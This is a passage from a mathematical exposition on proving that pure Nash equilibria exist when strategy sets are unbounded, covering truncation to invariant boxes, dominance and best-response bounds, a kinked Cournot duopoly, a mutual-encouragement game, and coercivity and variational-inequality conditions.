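For each player i, let K_i be a nonempty, compact and convex subset of S_i. Let K be the set of profiles in which every player j chooses from K_j, and let K_{-i} be the set of rivals' strategies s_{-i} in which every rival j does so. Suppose that for each player i:

1. for every s_{-i} in K_{-i} and every s_i in S_i outside K_i, some t_i in K_i satisfies u_i(t_i, s_{-i}) ≥ u_i(s_i, s_{-i});
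2. u_i is continuous on K;
3. for every s_{-i} in K_{-i}, u_i is quasi-concave in s_i on K_i.

Then the game on the sets K_i has a pure equilibrium, and every such equilibrium is also an equilibrium of the original game.

The existence theorem gives an equilibrium s* of the smaller game. Take any player i and any alternative s_i in S_i. If s_i lies in K_i, switching to it brings no gain, because s* is an equilibrium of the smaller game. If s_i lies outside K_i, condition 1 supplies a t_i in K_i with

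u_i(s_i, s*_{-i}) ≤ u_i(t_i, s*_{-i}) ≤ u_i(s*).

The second inequality holds because t_i is available in the smaller game. So no player gains by switching, and s* is an equilibrium of the original game.

The strategy t_i can depend on both s_i and s_{-i}. Payoffs need to be continuous and quasi-concave only on the sets K_i. Suppose a firm in the duopoly must pay a fixed cost of 10 for a night shift whenever it makes more than 8 units. Its profit then drops by 10 just above 8 units, but if K_i is [0,6], the drop lies outside K_i and only makes leaving K_i less attractive.

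When payoffs are continuous on K, condition 1 means that K is an invariant box, in which each player has a best response whenever the rivals' strategies are also in it. Some strategy in K_i is at least as good as every other strategy in K_i by Weierstrass's theorem, and at least as good as every strategy outside K_i by condition 1.

Calderón and Cotrina (2023), in *The generalized Nash game proposed by Rosen*, prove a version for games with a joint constraint on all players' strategies. They keep the profiles within some distance ρ of the origin and require that a player outside this ball can always move back into it without lowering their payoff. As printed, their condition also covers profiles at which two players are both beyond ρ. No game in which two players choose from [0,∞) can satisfy the condition at those profiles, because moving one player back leaves the other outside. Their proof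 uses the condition only when a single player leaves the ball, so the theorem holds if the condition is required only in that case. For a game without a joint constraint, a box is simpler than a ball, because a ball makes each player's limit depend on what the others choose.

### Strategies that lose to a fixed alternative

The easiest way to satisfy condition 1 is to find one strategy in K_i that strictly dominates every strategy outside K_i, meaning that it gives player i a higher payoff whatever the rivals do. This strategy is often zero. Suppose zero gives a payoff of 0, the benefit from any strategy is at most B, and the cost of every strategy above M exceeds B. Then zero strictly dominates every strategy above M, and K_i can be [0,M].

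A recent proof in *Equilibrium Architecture in Multi-Battle Contests with Count-Dependent Prizes* (2026) truncates in this way. Efforts that cost more than the largest possible prize lose to inactivity, which leaves each contestant with a compact interval of efforts. The resulting equilibrium is mixed, and for mixed equilibria it matters that a single strategy does the dominating. Suppose that a player has three strategies, and a rival has two:

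| Player's strategy | Rival plays 0 | Rival plays 1 | Rival mixes equally |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| 1 | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| 2 | 9 | 9 | 9 |

Strategy 2 does worse than strategy 0 when the rival plays 0, and worse than strategy 1 when the rival plays 1, so the set {0, 1} satisfies condition 1. But strategy 2 is the best response to a rival who plays 0 and 1 with equal probability. Truncation by dominance does work for mixed equilibria as well, because a fixed strategy that does better than another against every choice of the rivals also does better on average.

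A claim of dominance has to hold against everything the rivals might do. Che, Li and Luo (2026), in *Learning Against Nature*, study a zero-sum game between a decision-maker, who forms beliefs from signals of unknown precision, and an opponent called Nature, who chooses the precision to maximise the decision-maker's regret. Regret measures how far the decision-maker's beliefs are from those of someone who knows the precision. The paper cuts Nature's choices from [0,∞) to [0,C] on the ground that higher precisions are strictly dominated, but they are not. If the decision-maker always considers the two possible states equally likely, regret rises with precision, so every precision above C is better for Nature than every precision in [0,C]. In the paper's equilibrium, the decision-maker becomes nearly certain after extreme signals, so very precise signals leave little regret. High precisions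 therefore do badly against the decision-maker's equilibrium rule, but this is weaker than dominance, so the cap needs a separate argument.

The dominating strategy must also lie inside K_i. *Iterated Strict Dominance in General Games* (Chen, Long and Luo, 2007) gives an example in which two players each choose a number in [0,1]. If both numbers are at least 1/2, each player gets 1. A player whose number s is below 1/2 gets 1 + s if the rival's number is strictly between 2/3 and 5/6. In all other cases, each player's payoff is the number they chose.

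Every number below 1/2 is strictly dominated by a slightly higher number that is still below 1/2, so all of them are eliminated. In the remaining game, on [1/2,1], each player always gets 1, so every pair is an equilibrium. But (0.7, 0.7) is not an equilibrium of the original game, because a player who switches to 0.4 gets 1.4 instead of 1. Condition 1 fails because the dominating numbers all lie outside [1/2,1].

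Crescenzi (2025), in *Nested Removal of Strictly Dominated Strategies in Infinite Games*, compares removal rules that differ in which strategies may dominate a removed one: any strategy in the original game, only those that survived earlier rounds, or only those that also survive the current round. The strictest of these rules, from a 1990 paper by Gilboa, Kalai and Zemel, guarantees condition 1 in each round.

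Any finite number of such rounds is safe, because an equilibrium of the game left after each round is also an equilibrium of the game before it, but infinitely many rounds may not be safe. Suppose a single player names a non-negative number and receives it. We can remove every number strictly between 0 and 1, because 1 is better, then every number from 1 up to but not including 2, because 2 is better, and so on. Each number we remove is worse than one that survives that round, but in the end only 0 is left. Choosing 0 is an equilibrium of the remaining game, though it is the worst choice in the original game. Apt gets the same result in one step for players who name natural numbers, by removing every number except 0.

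### A bound on best responses

Dominance often gives a cap that is higher than necessary. We can usually find a lower one by working out each player's best response and showing that it never exceeds some M. This argument has a trap. Suppose that a single player chooses s in [0,∞) and receives

u(s) = s/(1 + s).

The payoff is 0.5 at s = 1, 0.9 at s = 9 and 0.99 at s = 99. It approaches 1 as s grows but never reaches it, so the player has no best response. The statement "every best response lies in [0,1]" is therefore vacuously true, and so is the same statement about [5,6]. If we truncate the strategy set to [0,1], the player chooses 1, which isn't an equilibrium of the original game.

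We therefore have to show that best responses exist, as well as where they lie. To show existence, a rough bound that may depend on the rivals' strategies is enough. Suppose that for each s_{-i} in K_{-i} there is a number L such that every strategy above L gives the player a lower payoff than playing 0. If the payoff is continuous in the player's own strategy, it has a maximum on [0,L], which is also the maximum on the whole half-line. The bound on best responses then implies that the maximum is attained in [0,M], even if L is much larger than M.

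Missing best responses also explain the failures in the previous examples. *Existence and Uniqueness of Maximal Reductions Under Iterated Strict Dominance* (Dufwenberg and Stegeman, 2002) showed that removing strictly dominated strategies can create false equilibria, but not if players always have best responses. Chen and colleagues proved a sharper result for a procedure that keeps removing strategies until none is strictly dominated, even by a strategy already removed. The reduced game has the same equilibria as the original if and only if, at each equilibrium of the reduced game, every player has a best response in the original game. In their example, a player whose rival chooses 0.7 has no best response, because choosing numbers closer to 1/2 from below brings the payoff ever closer to 1.5 without reaching it.

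### The duopoly without a capacity limit

We can now let the two firms in the duopoly produce any non-negative quantity. The price formula 15 − Q, where Q is total output, would make the price negative for outputs above 15, so we replace it with max(15 − Q, 0). Hurkens (2012) points out that "linear" demand really has this form, and that most authors ignore the kink where the price reaches zero or handle it incorrectly. Firm 1's profit is now

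u_1(q_1, q_2) = (max(15 − q_1 − q_2, 0) − 3)q_1.

The kink makes profit non-concave. If firm 2 produces nothing, firm 1's profit is 0 at 12 units, −45 at 15 and −54 at 18. The average of the profits at 12 and 18 is −27, which is more than the −45 at the midpoint. Profit is still quasi-concave, because it never falls and then rises again. But averages of quasi-concave payoffs may not be quasi-concave, so expected profit may not be either once firms are uncertain about each other. Hurkens found that when firms have private information about their costs, the kink can produce several symmetric equilibria.

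Truncation removes the problem:

1. Zero strictly dominates every quantity above 12. If firm 1 makes more than 12 units, the price is below 3, so it loses money on each unit.
2. Each firm has a best response to any quantity its rival makes, because profit is continuous on [0,12] and every larger quantity does worse than zero.
3. The best response is (12 − q_2)/2 if q_2 is below 12. Profit rises up to this quantity and falls after it, including beyond the kink, where it equals −3q_1. If q_2 is 12 or more, the best response is 0. All best responses therefore lie in [0,6].
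4. If both firms choose from [0,6], total output is at most 12 and the price is at least 3. The kink has gone, and profit is (12 − q_1 − q_2)q_1, which is concave in q_1.

The game on [0,6] is the duopoly with capacity limits, whose equilibrium is (4,4). By the lemma, (4,4) is also an equilibrium without the limits. The cap of 12 from step 1 would have been enough to prove existence, but it does not remove the kink, since the two firms could together produce up to 24 units.

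We can keep removing strategies after this cut. Against a rival who makes at most 6 units, the best response is at least 3, so 3 earns more than any smaller quantity. Against a rival who makes at least 3, the best response is at most 4.5, so 4.5 earns more than any larger quantity. The intervals [0,6], [3,6], [3,4.5], [3.75,4.5] and so on shrink to 4. This takes infinitely many rounds, but the strategy sets are compact and the payoffs are continuous. Dufwenberg and Stegeman showed that under these conditions the surviving strategies form a nonempty set that doesn't depend on the order of removal.

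Zhang, Johari and Rajagopal (2015), in *Competition and Efficiency of Coalitions in Cournot Games with Uncertainty*, instead deal with the kink by letting the price fall below zero at high outputs, so that it stays concave. Their firms can also choose any non-negative quantity, but a firm that produces more than the quantity at which the price reaches zero earns less than it would by producing nothing, so its output can be capped at that quantity. They regard the negative prices as harmless because they never occur in equilibrium. Allowing negative prices is reasonable for proving that an equilibrium exists, but it can change the number of equilibria.

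### A cap that turns out not to bind

Another approach is to choose arbitrary caps, solve the capped game, and check whether the equilibrium strategies are all below the caps. Suppose each player i chooses from [0, M_i], and s* is an equilibrium of the capped game with s*_i < M_i for every i. If each player's payoff is concave in their own strategy on all of [0,∞), then s* is also an equilibrium of the game without caps.

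To prove this, suppose that some t_i above M_i gives player i a higher payoff against s*_{-i}. For a small weight α > 0, the point z = (1 − α)s*_i + αt_i is still below the cap, and concavity gives

u_i(z, s*_{-i}) ≥ (1 − α)u_i(s*) + αu_i(t_i, s*_{-i}) > u_i(s*).

Player i could then gain by switching to z in the capped game, which contradicts s* being an equilibrium there. In other words, a local maximum of a concave function is a global maximum. The argument still holds if the equilibrium strategy is 0, because the cap restricts the player only from above.

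Quasi-concavity is not enough for this argument. Let a single player choose x in [0,∞) and receive

u(x) = min(x, 1) + max(0, x − 2).

This payoff rises to 1 at x = 1, stays at 1 until x = 2, and then rises without limit. It never falls, so it is quasi-concave. With a cap of 1.5, every x from 1 to 1.5 is optimal. The player might choose 1.2, which is below the cap, and no small change would raise the payoff. But without the cap, x = 4 would give 3, and the player would have no best response.

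The proof needs only that moving part of the way towards a better strategy is always an improvement. Calderón and Cotrina use this property, which they call semi-strict quasi-convexity because they work with losses instead of payoffs. Concave payoffs have it, as do payoffs that strictly rise to a peak and then strictly fall, such as a firm's profit in the duopoly with the kink. The payoff in the example lacks it because it is flat between 1 and 2.

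An equilibrium at the cap may or may not remain an equilibrium when the cap is removed. The 2026 paper *How damaging is zero-sum thinking to an agent's interests when the world is positive-sum?* includes a duopoly in which each firm has capacity K. With the numbers used here, its formula gives an equilibrium output of min{K, 4} per firm. When K is 3, both firms make 3 units only because of the cap, and each would rather make 4.5 if the other still made 3. When K is 4, both firms are at the cap, but (4, 4) is still an equilibrium without it.

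Calderón and Cotrina show that when payoffs are concave, it is enough to check the boundary. With one cap M_i per player, their condition is that whenever the rivals are within their caps, player i has some strategy below M_i that is at least as good as M_i. If player i is at the cap in equilibrium, that lower strategy is also a best response in the capped game, so by the argument above, player i can't gain by going beyond the cap. When the payoff is differentiable, it is enough that its slope at the cap is zero or negative. For the profit function (12 − q_1 − q_2)q_1, the slope at a cap of M is 12 − 2M − q_2, which is never positive if M is at least 6.

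A cap of 5 fails this test when the rival makes less than 2 units, even though both outputs in the capped equilibrium (4, 4) are below the cap. The boundary test is therefore more demanding, but we can apply it without knowing the equilibrium. It requires concave payoffs. The payoff min(x, 1) + max(0, x − 2), for example, passes the test with a cap of 1.5, because x = 1 is as good as x = 1.5, but the uncapped game has no equilibrium. If payoffs are only quasi-concave, we have to compare every strategy outside K_i with one inside it, as in condition 1 of the lemma.

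Raising the cap until it stops binding may never work. In *Coarse Agents and Intergroup Phenomena* (2026), a player who expects effort m from a partner has the best response

min{ē, (1 + tm)/c},

where ē is the cap, c reflects the cost of effort, and t measures how much the partner's effort raises the return on the player's own. Take two identical players who predict each other correctly. If t = 1 and c = 2, both choose an effort of 1 whenever ē is at least 1. If t = 2 and c = 1, each wants to put in 1 plus twice the other's effort, so both are at the cap however high it is. Without a cap, this second game has no equilibrium. The paper's own model keeps the cap as a real limit on effort, so its equilibrium doesn't need to survive without one.

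### Equilibria that truncation loses

The lemma guarantees that truncation creates no false equilibria, but truncation can still lose real ones. Suppose that the two firms have no costs and that the price is max(12 − Q, 0), so that firm 1's profit is

u_1(q_1, q_2) = max(12 − q_1 − q_2, 0)q_1.

If firm 2 makes less than 12 units, firm 1's best response is again (12 − q_2)/2. If firm 2 makes 12 or more, the price is zero whatever firm 1 does, so every quantity gives firm 1 a profit of 0 and is a best response. Every pair in which both firms make at least 12 units, including (12,12), is therefore an equilibrium.

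The truncation to [0,6] still meets all the lemma's conditions. Making 6 units is at least as good as making any larger quantity, whatever the rival does. On [0,6] the game has one equilibrium, (4,4), in which each firm earns 16. This is also an equilibrium of the original game, but the truncation excludes the others. A cap of 12 would keep (12,12) but exclude the pairs above it.

These equilibria also disappear if the price can go negative. At (12,12) the price would be −12, and either firm would do better by producing nothing. The version of Zhang, Johari and Rajagopal's model without uncertainty has no production costs, so its unique equilibrium depends on allowing negative prices.

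The equilibria lost by truncation don't matter if the only question is whether an equilibrium exists. Arguably, (12,12) can also be ignored as a prediction, because making 4 units is never worse than making 12 and is better whenever the rival makes less than 8. But a proof that the truncated game has only one equilibrium doesn't show that the original game has only one.

To keep every equilibrium, we need a stronger condition. For every s_i outside K_i and every s_{-i} in S_{-i}, some strategy of player i must do strictly better than s_i against s_{-i}. Then s_i is never a best response, so every equilibrium lies in K. Each one remains an equilibrium after truncation, because truncation only removes alternatives. If condition 1 of the lemma also holds, the original and truncated games have exactly the same equilibria.

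Unlike condition 1, this condition requires a strict comparison, and it must hold for every choice the rivals could make from their original strategy sets. The duopoly with a unit cost of 3 satisfies it because a firm's profit strictly falls as its output rises above 6, whatever its rival makes. So (4,4) is the only equilibrium even without capacity limits. With no costs, the condition fails when the rival makes 12 units or more, because every quantity then earns 0.

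A strict comparison against rivals inside K is not enough. Let two players choose any non-negative numbers, and let each player's payoff be

u_i(s) = −(s_i − s_j²/2)²,

where j is the other player. When the rival's number is at most 1, the unique best response is at most 1/2, so the truncation to [0,1] is valid and every number outside it does strictly worse than the best response. The truncated game has one equilibrium, (0,0). The original game also has an equilibrium at (2,2), because 2²/2 = 2. Neither player would go beyond 1 if the other stayed within it, but they can both be outside together.

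Strict dominance avoids this problem because it holds against all the rivals' strategies. Chen and colleagues proved that every equilibrium survives the repeated removal of strictly dominated strategies, even over infinitely many rounds. A strategy weakly dominates another if it is at least as good against everything and better against something. Removing weakly dominated strategies can eliminate equilibria. Apt adds a third option, "edge", to Matching Pennies, and both players lose 1 whenever either chooses it. The only pure equilibrium is for both to choose edge, since neither can then gain by switching alone. But heads and tails both weakly dominate edge, and removing it leaves ordinary Matching Pennies, which has no pure equilibrium. The set {heads, tails} satisfies condition 1 but isn't convex. When all the lemma's conditions hold, truncation can lose some equilibria but never all, because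 the truncated game has at least one.

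## What if no single bound holds for every choice of the rivals?

In the duopoly, neither firm wants to make more than 6 units, whatever its rival does. In many other models each best response is finite but grows with the rivals' strategies, so no single bound holds for every choice they make. Whether an equilibrium exists then depends on how fast best responses grow.

### A game of mutual encouragement

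Suppose two partners choose efforts s_1 and s_2 in [0,∞), and each partner's effort makes the other's more productive. Player i's payoff is

u_i(s) = s_i(1 + b s_j) − s_i²/2,

where j is the other player and b > 0 measures how strongly they encourage each other. The payoff is strictly concave in s_i, with slope 1 + b s_j − s_i, so the only best response is 1 + b s_j. A player who chooses s_i instead loses (1 + b s_j − s_i)²/2.

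With b = 0.5, the best response is 1 if the partner's effort is 0, 6 if it is 10, and 51 if it is 100. Strict dominance doesn't give a cap either. Every effort t above 1 is the best response to a partner's effort of (t − 1)/b, so no other effort strictly dominates it.

The truncation lemma doesn't need a bound that holds against every effort, however. It needs only an invariant box, so the bound has to hold only when the partner stays within it too. If the partner's effort is at most M, the best response is at most 1 + bM, and this is no more than M when

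M ≥ 1/(1 − b),

provided that b is below 1. With b = 0.5, [0,M] works for both players if M is at least 2, and the lemma then gives an equilibrium.

To find the equilibrium, we subtract s_2 = 1 + b s_1 from s_1 = 1 + b s_2. This gives s_1 − s_2 = −b(s_1 − s_2), so the efforts are equal, and both are 1/(1 − b). With b = 0.5, each partner chooses 2 and receives 2. A cap of 1.5 would give a false equilibrium at (1.5, 1.5), where each partner would rather choose 1.75.

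The same reasoning covers many other games on [0,∞). Suppose that best responses always exist and never exceed A + bm, where m is the largest of the rivals' strategies and b is below 1. Then restricting every player to [0, A/(1 − b)] gives an invariant box. This box also contains every equilibrium, because the largest strategy m in an equilibrium satisfies m ≤ A + bm. Best responses can grow quickly at first, as long as they slow down later. For example, if the best response is 1 + 5√s_j, then [0,27] works, since 1 + 5√27 is about 26.98.

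Any game with an equilibrium has an invariant box, namely the one containing only that equilibrium. In principle, then, looking for an invariant box doesn't rule out any game that has an equilibrium. The practical problem is to find a box without already knowing the equilibrium.

### When encouragement is too strong

If b is 1 or more, the game has no equilibrium. Adding the two best-response equations gives

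s_1 + s_2 = 2 + b(s_1 + s_2),

which is impossible because the right side is larger than the left. Each player still has a best response to everything the partner might do, unlike in the game where players receive whatever number they name. The trouble is that each partner always wants to do more than the other.

With a cap of M on both efforts, the only equilibrium is (M, M). If player i were below the cap, i's effort would be s_i = 1 + b s_j, which is more than s_j. Player j would then also be below the cap, so by the same argument s_j would be more than s_i, which is a contradiction.

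Raising the cap doesn't bring the players closer to an equilibrium. With b = 1, each player at (M, M) would gain exactly 1/2 by moving to M + 1, whether M is 10 or 10,000. At every other profile, at least one player can gain 1/2 or more. This is because the amounts by which the two players fall short of their best responses, 1 + s_2 − s_1 and 1 + s_1 − s_2, add up to 2, so at least one of them is 1 or more. With b = 2, the gain at (M, M) grows with M. At (10, 10), each player would gain 60.5 by moving to 21.

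Adding players can have the same effect as raising b. If there are n players and each responds to the sum of the others' efforts, the condition for an equilibrium is (n − 1)b < 1. With b = 0.5, two players each choose an effort of 2 in equilibrium, but if a third player joins, no equilibrium exists.

The partners may also encourage each other unequally. If player i's best response is 1 + b_i s_j, solving the two equations gives

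s_1 = (1 + b_1)/(1 − b_1b_2) and s_2 = (1 + b_2)/(1 − b_1b_2).

An equilibrium exists if and only if b_1b_2 is below 1. Substituting one equation into the other gives s_1 = 1 + b_1 + b_1b_2s_1, which no non-negative s_1 satisfies when b_1b_2 is 1 or more.

One player may therefore respond more than one for one if the other responds weakly enough. With b_1 = 2 and b_2 = 0.4, the equilibrium is (15,7). The box [0,20] × [0,9] is invariant, because within it player 1's best response is at most 19 and player 2's is at most 9. The two players cannot share a cap M, because player 1's best response to M is 1 + 2M, which exceeds M.

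If b_2 rises to 0.6, the product is 1.2 and the equilibrium disappears. With a common cap of 100, player 1 chooses 100 and player 2 chooses 61. Only player 1 is at the cap, and would choose 123 in response to player 2's 61 if the cap allowed it. We therefore have to look at every player's cap when checking a capped equilibrium.

### An effort model with a real cap

The model in *Coarse Agents and Intergroup Phenomena* has almost the same payoffs, but it assumes a highest possible effort ē. Two workers with efforts e_i and e_j complete a task with probability

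κ(e_i + e_j + t e_i e_j),

where t lies between 0 and 1. Each receives a bonus of 1 if the task succeeds and pays an effort cost of x_i e_i²/2. After division by κ, the part of worker i's payoff that depends on e_i is

e_i(1 + t e_j) − c_i e_i²/2, where c_i = x_i/κ.

With c_i = 1, this is the mutual-encouragement game with b = t.

The cap ē keeps the formula for the probability of success from giving values above 1, as it eventually would if ē grew and nothing else changed. The paper requires κ to be at most 1/(2ē + ē²), so a higher cap can force κ down, which raises c_i if x_i stays the same.

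With the cap, the paper proves that an equilibrium exists for any positive costs, using Brouwer's theorem, and that it is unique. It also gives a condition for all efforts to be below the cap:

c_i > t + 1/ē for every worker i.

This is equivalent to (1 + tē)/c_i < ē, so a worker's best response to a partner at the cap is below the cap. This is a strict version of the invariant-box condition. With t = 0.5 and c_i = 1, it requires ē > 2. If ē is 3 and κ is 1/15, two workers in the same department each choose an effort of 2, and their task succeeds with probability 0.4.

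For two such workers, the uncapped equations have a solution only if t² < c_1c_2, which is the condition b_1b_2 < 1 with b_i = t/c_i. The paper's results on how best to form teams require the condition that keeps efforts below the cap.

### Equilibria of games with ever larger caps

We can prove that an equilibrium exists, without finding an invariant box, by solving games with larger and larger caps and taking a limit. Suppose each S_i is a nonempty, closed and convex subset of a Euclidean space, and each u_i is continuous on S and quasi-concave in s_i. For each whole number m, we restrict each player i to the strategies in S_i within distance m of the origin. Once m is large enough for these sets to be nonempty, the existence theorem gives an equilibrium s^m of the capped game.

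If some sequence of these equilibria with growing caps stays bounded, the full game has an equilibrium. The proof is as follows:

1. A bounded sequence has a convergent subsequence. Let s* be its limit, which lies in S because S is closed.
2. Take any player i and any alternative t_i in S_i. Once m is at least as large as the distance of t_i from the origin, t_i is available in the capped game, so u_i(s^m) ≥ u_i(t_i, s_{-i}^m).
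3. By continuity, the inequality survives in the limit, so u_i(s*) ≥ u_i(t_i, s*_{-i}).

No player can gain by switching from s*, so s* is an equilibrium. The argument works because each fixed alternative is available once the cap is large enough, even though no single capped game contains all of them.

In the mutual-encouragement game, both players choose the same effort in the capped equilibrium:

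| Cap | b = 0.5 | b = 0.9 | b = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| 20 | 2 | 10 | 20 |
| 100 | 2 | 10 | 100 |

The efforts stay bounded when b is 0.5 or 0.9, but not when b is 1. A computer experiment with caps of up to 5 couldn't distinguish b = 0.9 from b = 1, so the argument needs a proof that the equilibria stay bounded.

An unbounded sequence of equilibria of the capped games doesn't prove that the original game has no equilibrium. In the previous section's game with best responses s_j²/2, both (0, 0) and (2, 2) are equilibria. With any cap M above 2, (M, M) is also an equilibrium of the capped game. If we picked (M, M) each time, the sequence would grow without bound as we raised the cap.

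Fakhar, Hajisharifi and Soltani (2023), in *Noncoercive and Noncontinuous Equilibrium Problems*, use the same growing truncations for a wider class of problems, including some in infinite dimensions. When the truncated solutions are unbounded, they look at the directions in which those solutions could go to infinity. The full problem has a solution if their conditions rule out every such direction.

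### Conditions that keep equilibria bounded

Boundary or coercivity conditions are assumptions about payoffs far from the origin that keep capped equilibria bounded. Khan and colleagues quote a 1992 paper in which Guoqiang Tian called such assumptions "absolutely necessary" when strategy sets aren't compact. Khan and colleagues compare these assumptions with stability conditions for a random process, under which the process tends to return whenever it drifts too far. Repeated best responses behave similarly in the mutual-encouragement game with b = 0.5, where partners who start at 100 move to 51, 26.5, 14.25 and so on towards 2. If b = 1, partners who start at 0 move to 1, 2, 3 and so on without end.

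One boundary condition requires each player i to have a compact convex set K_i such that, at every profile outside the product K of these sets, some player gains by switching to a strategy in their own K_i. Once the caps are large enough that the capped strategy sets contain K, every equilibrium of the capped game lies in K, and the limit argument applies.

The mutual-encouragement game meets this condition when b is at most 1/2, with K_i = [0,3]. The condition fails for larger b, even though an equilibrium exists for every b below 1. For example, when b = 0.75, the equilibrium is (4,4). If both players are at 100, each player's best response is 76. Moving into [0,10], say, would make a player worse off, because every effort in that interval is at least 66 away from the best response, while 100 is only 24 away. Any other bounded set fails in the same way when both players are far enough outside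 it.

We can use a weaker condition. For strategies in [0,∞), suppose there is a number M such that, whenever the largest strategy r in a profile is above M, at least one player gains by switching to a strategy no larger than r, even if that strategy is still above M. Any common cap that allows r also allows this switch, so no capped equilibrium can have a strategy above M. The mutual-encouragement game satisfies this condition for every b below 1. If the larger effort r is above 1/(1 − b), the best response of the player choosing r is at most 1 + br, which is less than r.

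*On the existence of equilibria in generalized games* (Tian, 1992) develops boundary conditions further and extends a classical existence theorem to some non-compact strategy sets. *On the existence of equilibria in games with arbitrary strategy spaces* (Tian, 2015) replaces continuity and quasi-concavity with one condition that is necessary and sufficient for a pure equilibrium. As with diagonal transfer quasi-concavity, verifying this condition can be as hard as the original problem. According to Khan and colleagues, a theorem in the 2015 paper requires a compact subset on which conditions for existence hold.

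### A test based on marginal payoffs

If payoffs are differentiable and concave in each player's own strategy, we can use their slopes. Let L_i(s) = −∂u_i/∂s_i, which is the rate at which player i loses by raising s_i, and let L(s) be the list of these rates. A profile s* is an equilibrium exactly when

L(s*)·(t − s*) ≥ 0 for every t in S.

Finding such a profile is called a variational inequality problem. When S is closed and convex, it has exactly one solution if L is continuous and uniformly monotone, which means that for some μ > 0,

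(L(s) − L(t))·(s − t) ≥ μ|s − t|² for all s and t in S.

This result doesn't require S to be bounded. Herty, Steffensen and Thünen (2020), in *Solving Quadratic Multi-Leader-Follower Games by Smoothing the Follower's Best Response*, apply it to games in which several leaders choose while anticipating how a follower will respond. In an electricity market, the leaders could be generators and the follower the operator that dispatches their power. The follower's response can have kinks, so Herty et al. replace it with a smooth approximation. They prove that the smoothed game has exactly one equilibrium, even if the leaders' strategy sets are unbounded.

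In the mutual-encouragement game, L_i(s) = s_i − 1 − b s_j. If d = s − t, the left side of the inequality is

d_1² + d_2² − 2b d_1d_2 ≥ (1 − b)|d|²,

because 2d_1d_2 is at most |d|². The condition therefore holds with μ = 1 − b whenever b is below 1.

Uniform monotonicity also keeps capped equilibria bounded. A capped equilibrium s satisfies L(s)·(0 − s) ≥ 0, because the zero profile is always available. Uniform monotonicity gives (L(s) − L(0))·s ≥ μ|s|². Together, these give μ|s|² ≤ −L(0)·s, so |s| is at most |L(0)|/μ. In this game L(0) = (−1, −1), and the bound is √2/(1 − b), which equals the length of the equilibrium profile.

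For unequal partners, the test as stated requires b_1 + b_2 < 2. It fails for b_1 = 2 and b_2 = 0.4, although (15,7) is an equilibrium. Multiplying a player's payoff by a positive number doesn't change their best responses, so we can multiply player 1's payoff by b_2 and player 2's by b_1. The left side of the inequality becomes

b_2d_1² + b_1d_2² − 2b_1b_2d_1d_2,

which is positive for every nonzero d exactly when b_1b_2 is below 1. It is then at least some positive multiple of |d|², so the rescaled test succeeds whenever an equilibrium exists.

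Herty and colleagues also give an existence proof for their unsmoothed game that replaces compactness with a condition on a potential. A potential is a single function that changes by the same amount as a player's payoff whenever that player alone switches. The mutual-encouragement game has the potential

P(s) = s_1 + s_2 + b s_1s_2 − (s_1² + s_2²)/2.

If P has a maximum, the profile that attains it is an equilibrium, because a player who could gain by switching would also raise P. When b is below 1, P falls without limit in every direction, so it has a maximum and we don't need a fixed-point theorem. When b = 1, P equals 2r at (r, r), so it has no maximum.

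### A test based on total gains

Zhang and colleagues use the Nikaido–Isoda function Ψ(x, p), the sum of what each player would gain by switching alone from x_i to p_i. They assume that, for some fixed profile p, the profiles x with Ψ(x, p) ≤ 0 form a bounded set, so the sum is positive far from the origin. No player gains by switching at an equilibrium, which means Ψ(x, p) ≤ 0 there, so all equilibria, including those of large capped games, lie in the bounded set.

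In the mutual-encouragement game, taking p = (0,0) gives

Ψ(x, p) = (x_1² + x_2²)/2 − x_1 − x_2 − 2b x_1x_2.

At x = (r, r), this equals (1 − 2b)r² − 2r. If b is above 1/2, it is negative for every positive r, so the set is unbounded. Changing p affects only the linear and constant terms, so the condition fails for every p. It therefore cannot establish the equilibria that exist for b between 1/2 and 1. The directional test of Fakhar and colleagues, applied to total gains, also fails for these values, because moving to a fixed profile becomes less and less attractive as both efforts grow together.

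With b = 0.75, the condition fails even if p is the equilibrium (4,4). At (100,100), each player would gain 288 by moving to the best response of 76 but lose 2,304 by moving to 4, so Ψ is −4,608.

The marginal test avoids this problem. Because payoffs are concave in each player's own strategy, the gain from moving all the way to p_i is at most what the slope at x_i would predict. Adding over the players gives

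Ψ(x, p) ≤ L(x)·(x − p).

So if total gains are positive outside some bounded set, L(x)·(x − p) is positive there too. This weaker property is enough for the limit argument, because a capped equilibrium x satisfies L(x)·(p − x) ≥ 0 whenever p is available. For differentiable payoffs, the marginal version covers every game that the total-gain condition covers, and more. But the total-gain condition doesn't require derivatives, and Zhang and colleagues also prove their theorem for certain infinite-dimensional spaces, with payoffs continuous in the weak topology.

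They note that the condition is usually difficult to satisfy with three or more players, but give a much simpler one for two-player zero-sum games. Each player's payoff need only fall without limit as that player's strategy moves far away while the rival stays at some fixed strategy. Continuity and concavity assumptions still apply.

For example, let two players choose any real numbers x and y, and let

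u_1(x, y) = x − x²/2 + 3xy + y²/2 − y and u_2(x, y) = −u_1(x, y).

When the rival is at 0, each player's payoff falls without limit as that player moves away from 0. The two 3xy terms cancel in the total gain from moving to (0,0), leaving (x² + y²)/2 − x − y. This is positive far from the origin, so an equilibrium exists.

The best responses are x = 1 + 3y and y = 1 − 3x, and the equilibrium is (0.4, −0.2). Each player's best response changes by three times as much as the rival's strategy, so the only invariant box is the equilibrium itself. If player 1's interval has length ℓ, player 2's must have length at least 3ℓ to contain all the best responses, and player 1's must then have length at least 9ℓ, which is possible only if ℓ = 0. Coercivity can therefore prove existence even when there is no invariant box larger than the equilibrium point.

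### What remains without a boundary condition

Strategies can grow without limit even when payoffs are bounded. In Wald's largest-integer game, the player who names the larger whole number wins 1 from the other. If neither player may go above M, both name M and tie. As M grows, these equilibria have no limit among ordinary strategies, pure or mixed. According to Khan and colleagues, Wald proved that approximate mixed equilibria exist in a zero-sum game when one player has finitely many actions and the other's actions can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. But in the largest-integer game, where both players choose from all the whole numbers, even approximate mixed equilibria don't exist.

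The finitely additive mixed strategies of Khan and colleagues restore existence whenever payoffs are bounded. Formally, such a strategy p assigns a probability between 0 and 1 to every subset of a player's strategy set X, with

p(X) = 1 and p(A ∪ B) = p(A) + p(B) whenever A and B don't overlap.

If p gives each whole number probability 0, then for any given number, the player names a larger one with probability 1, so the strategy behaves like naming an infinitely large number.

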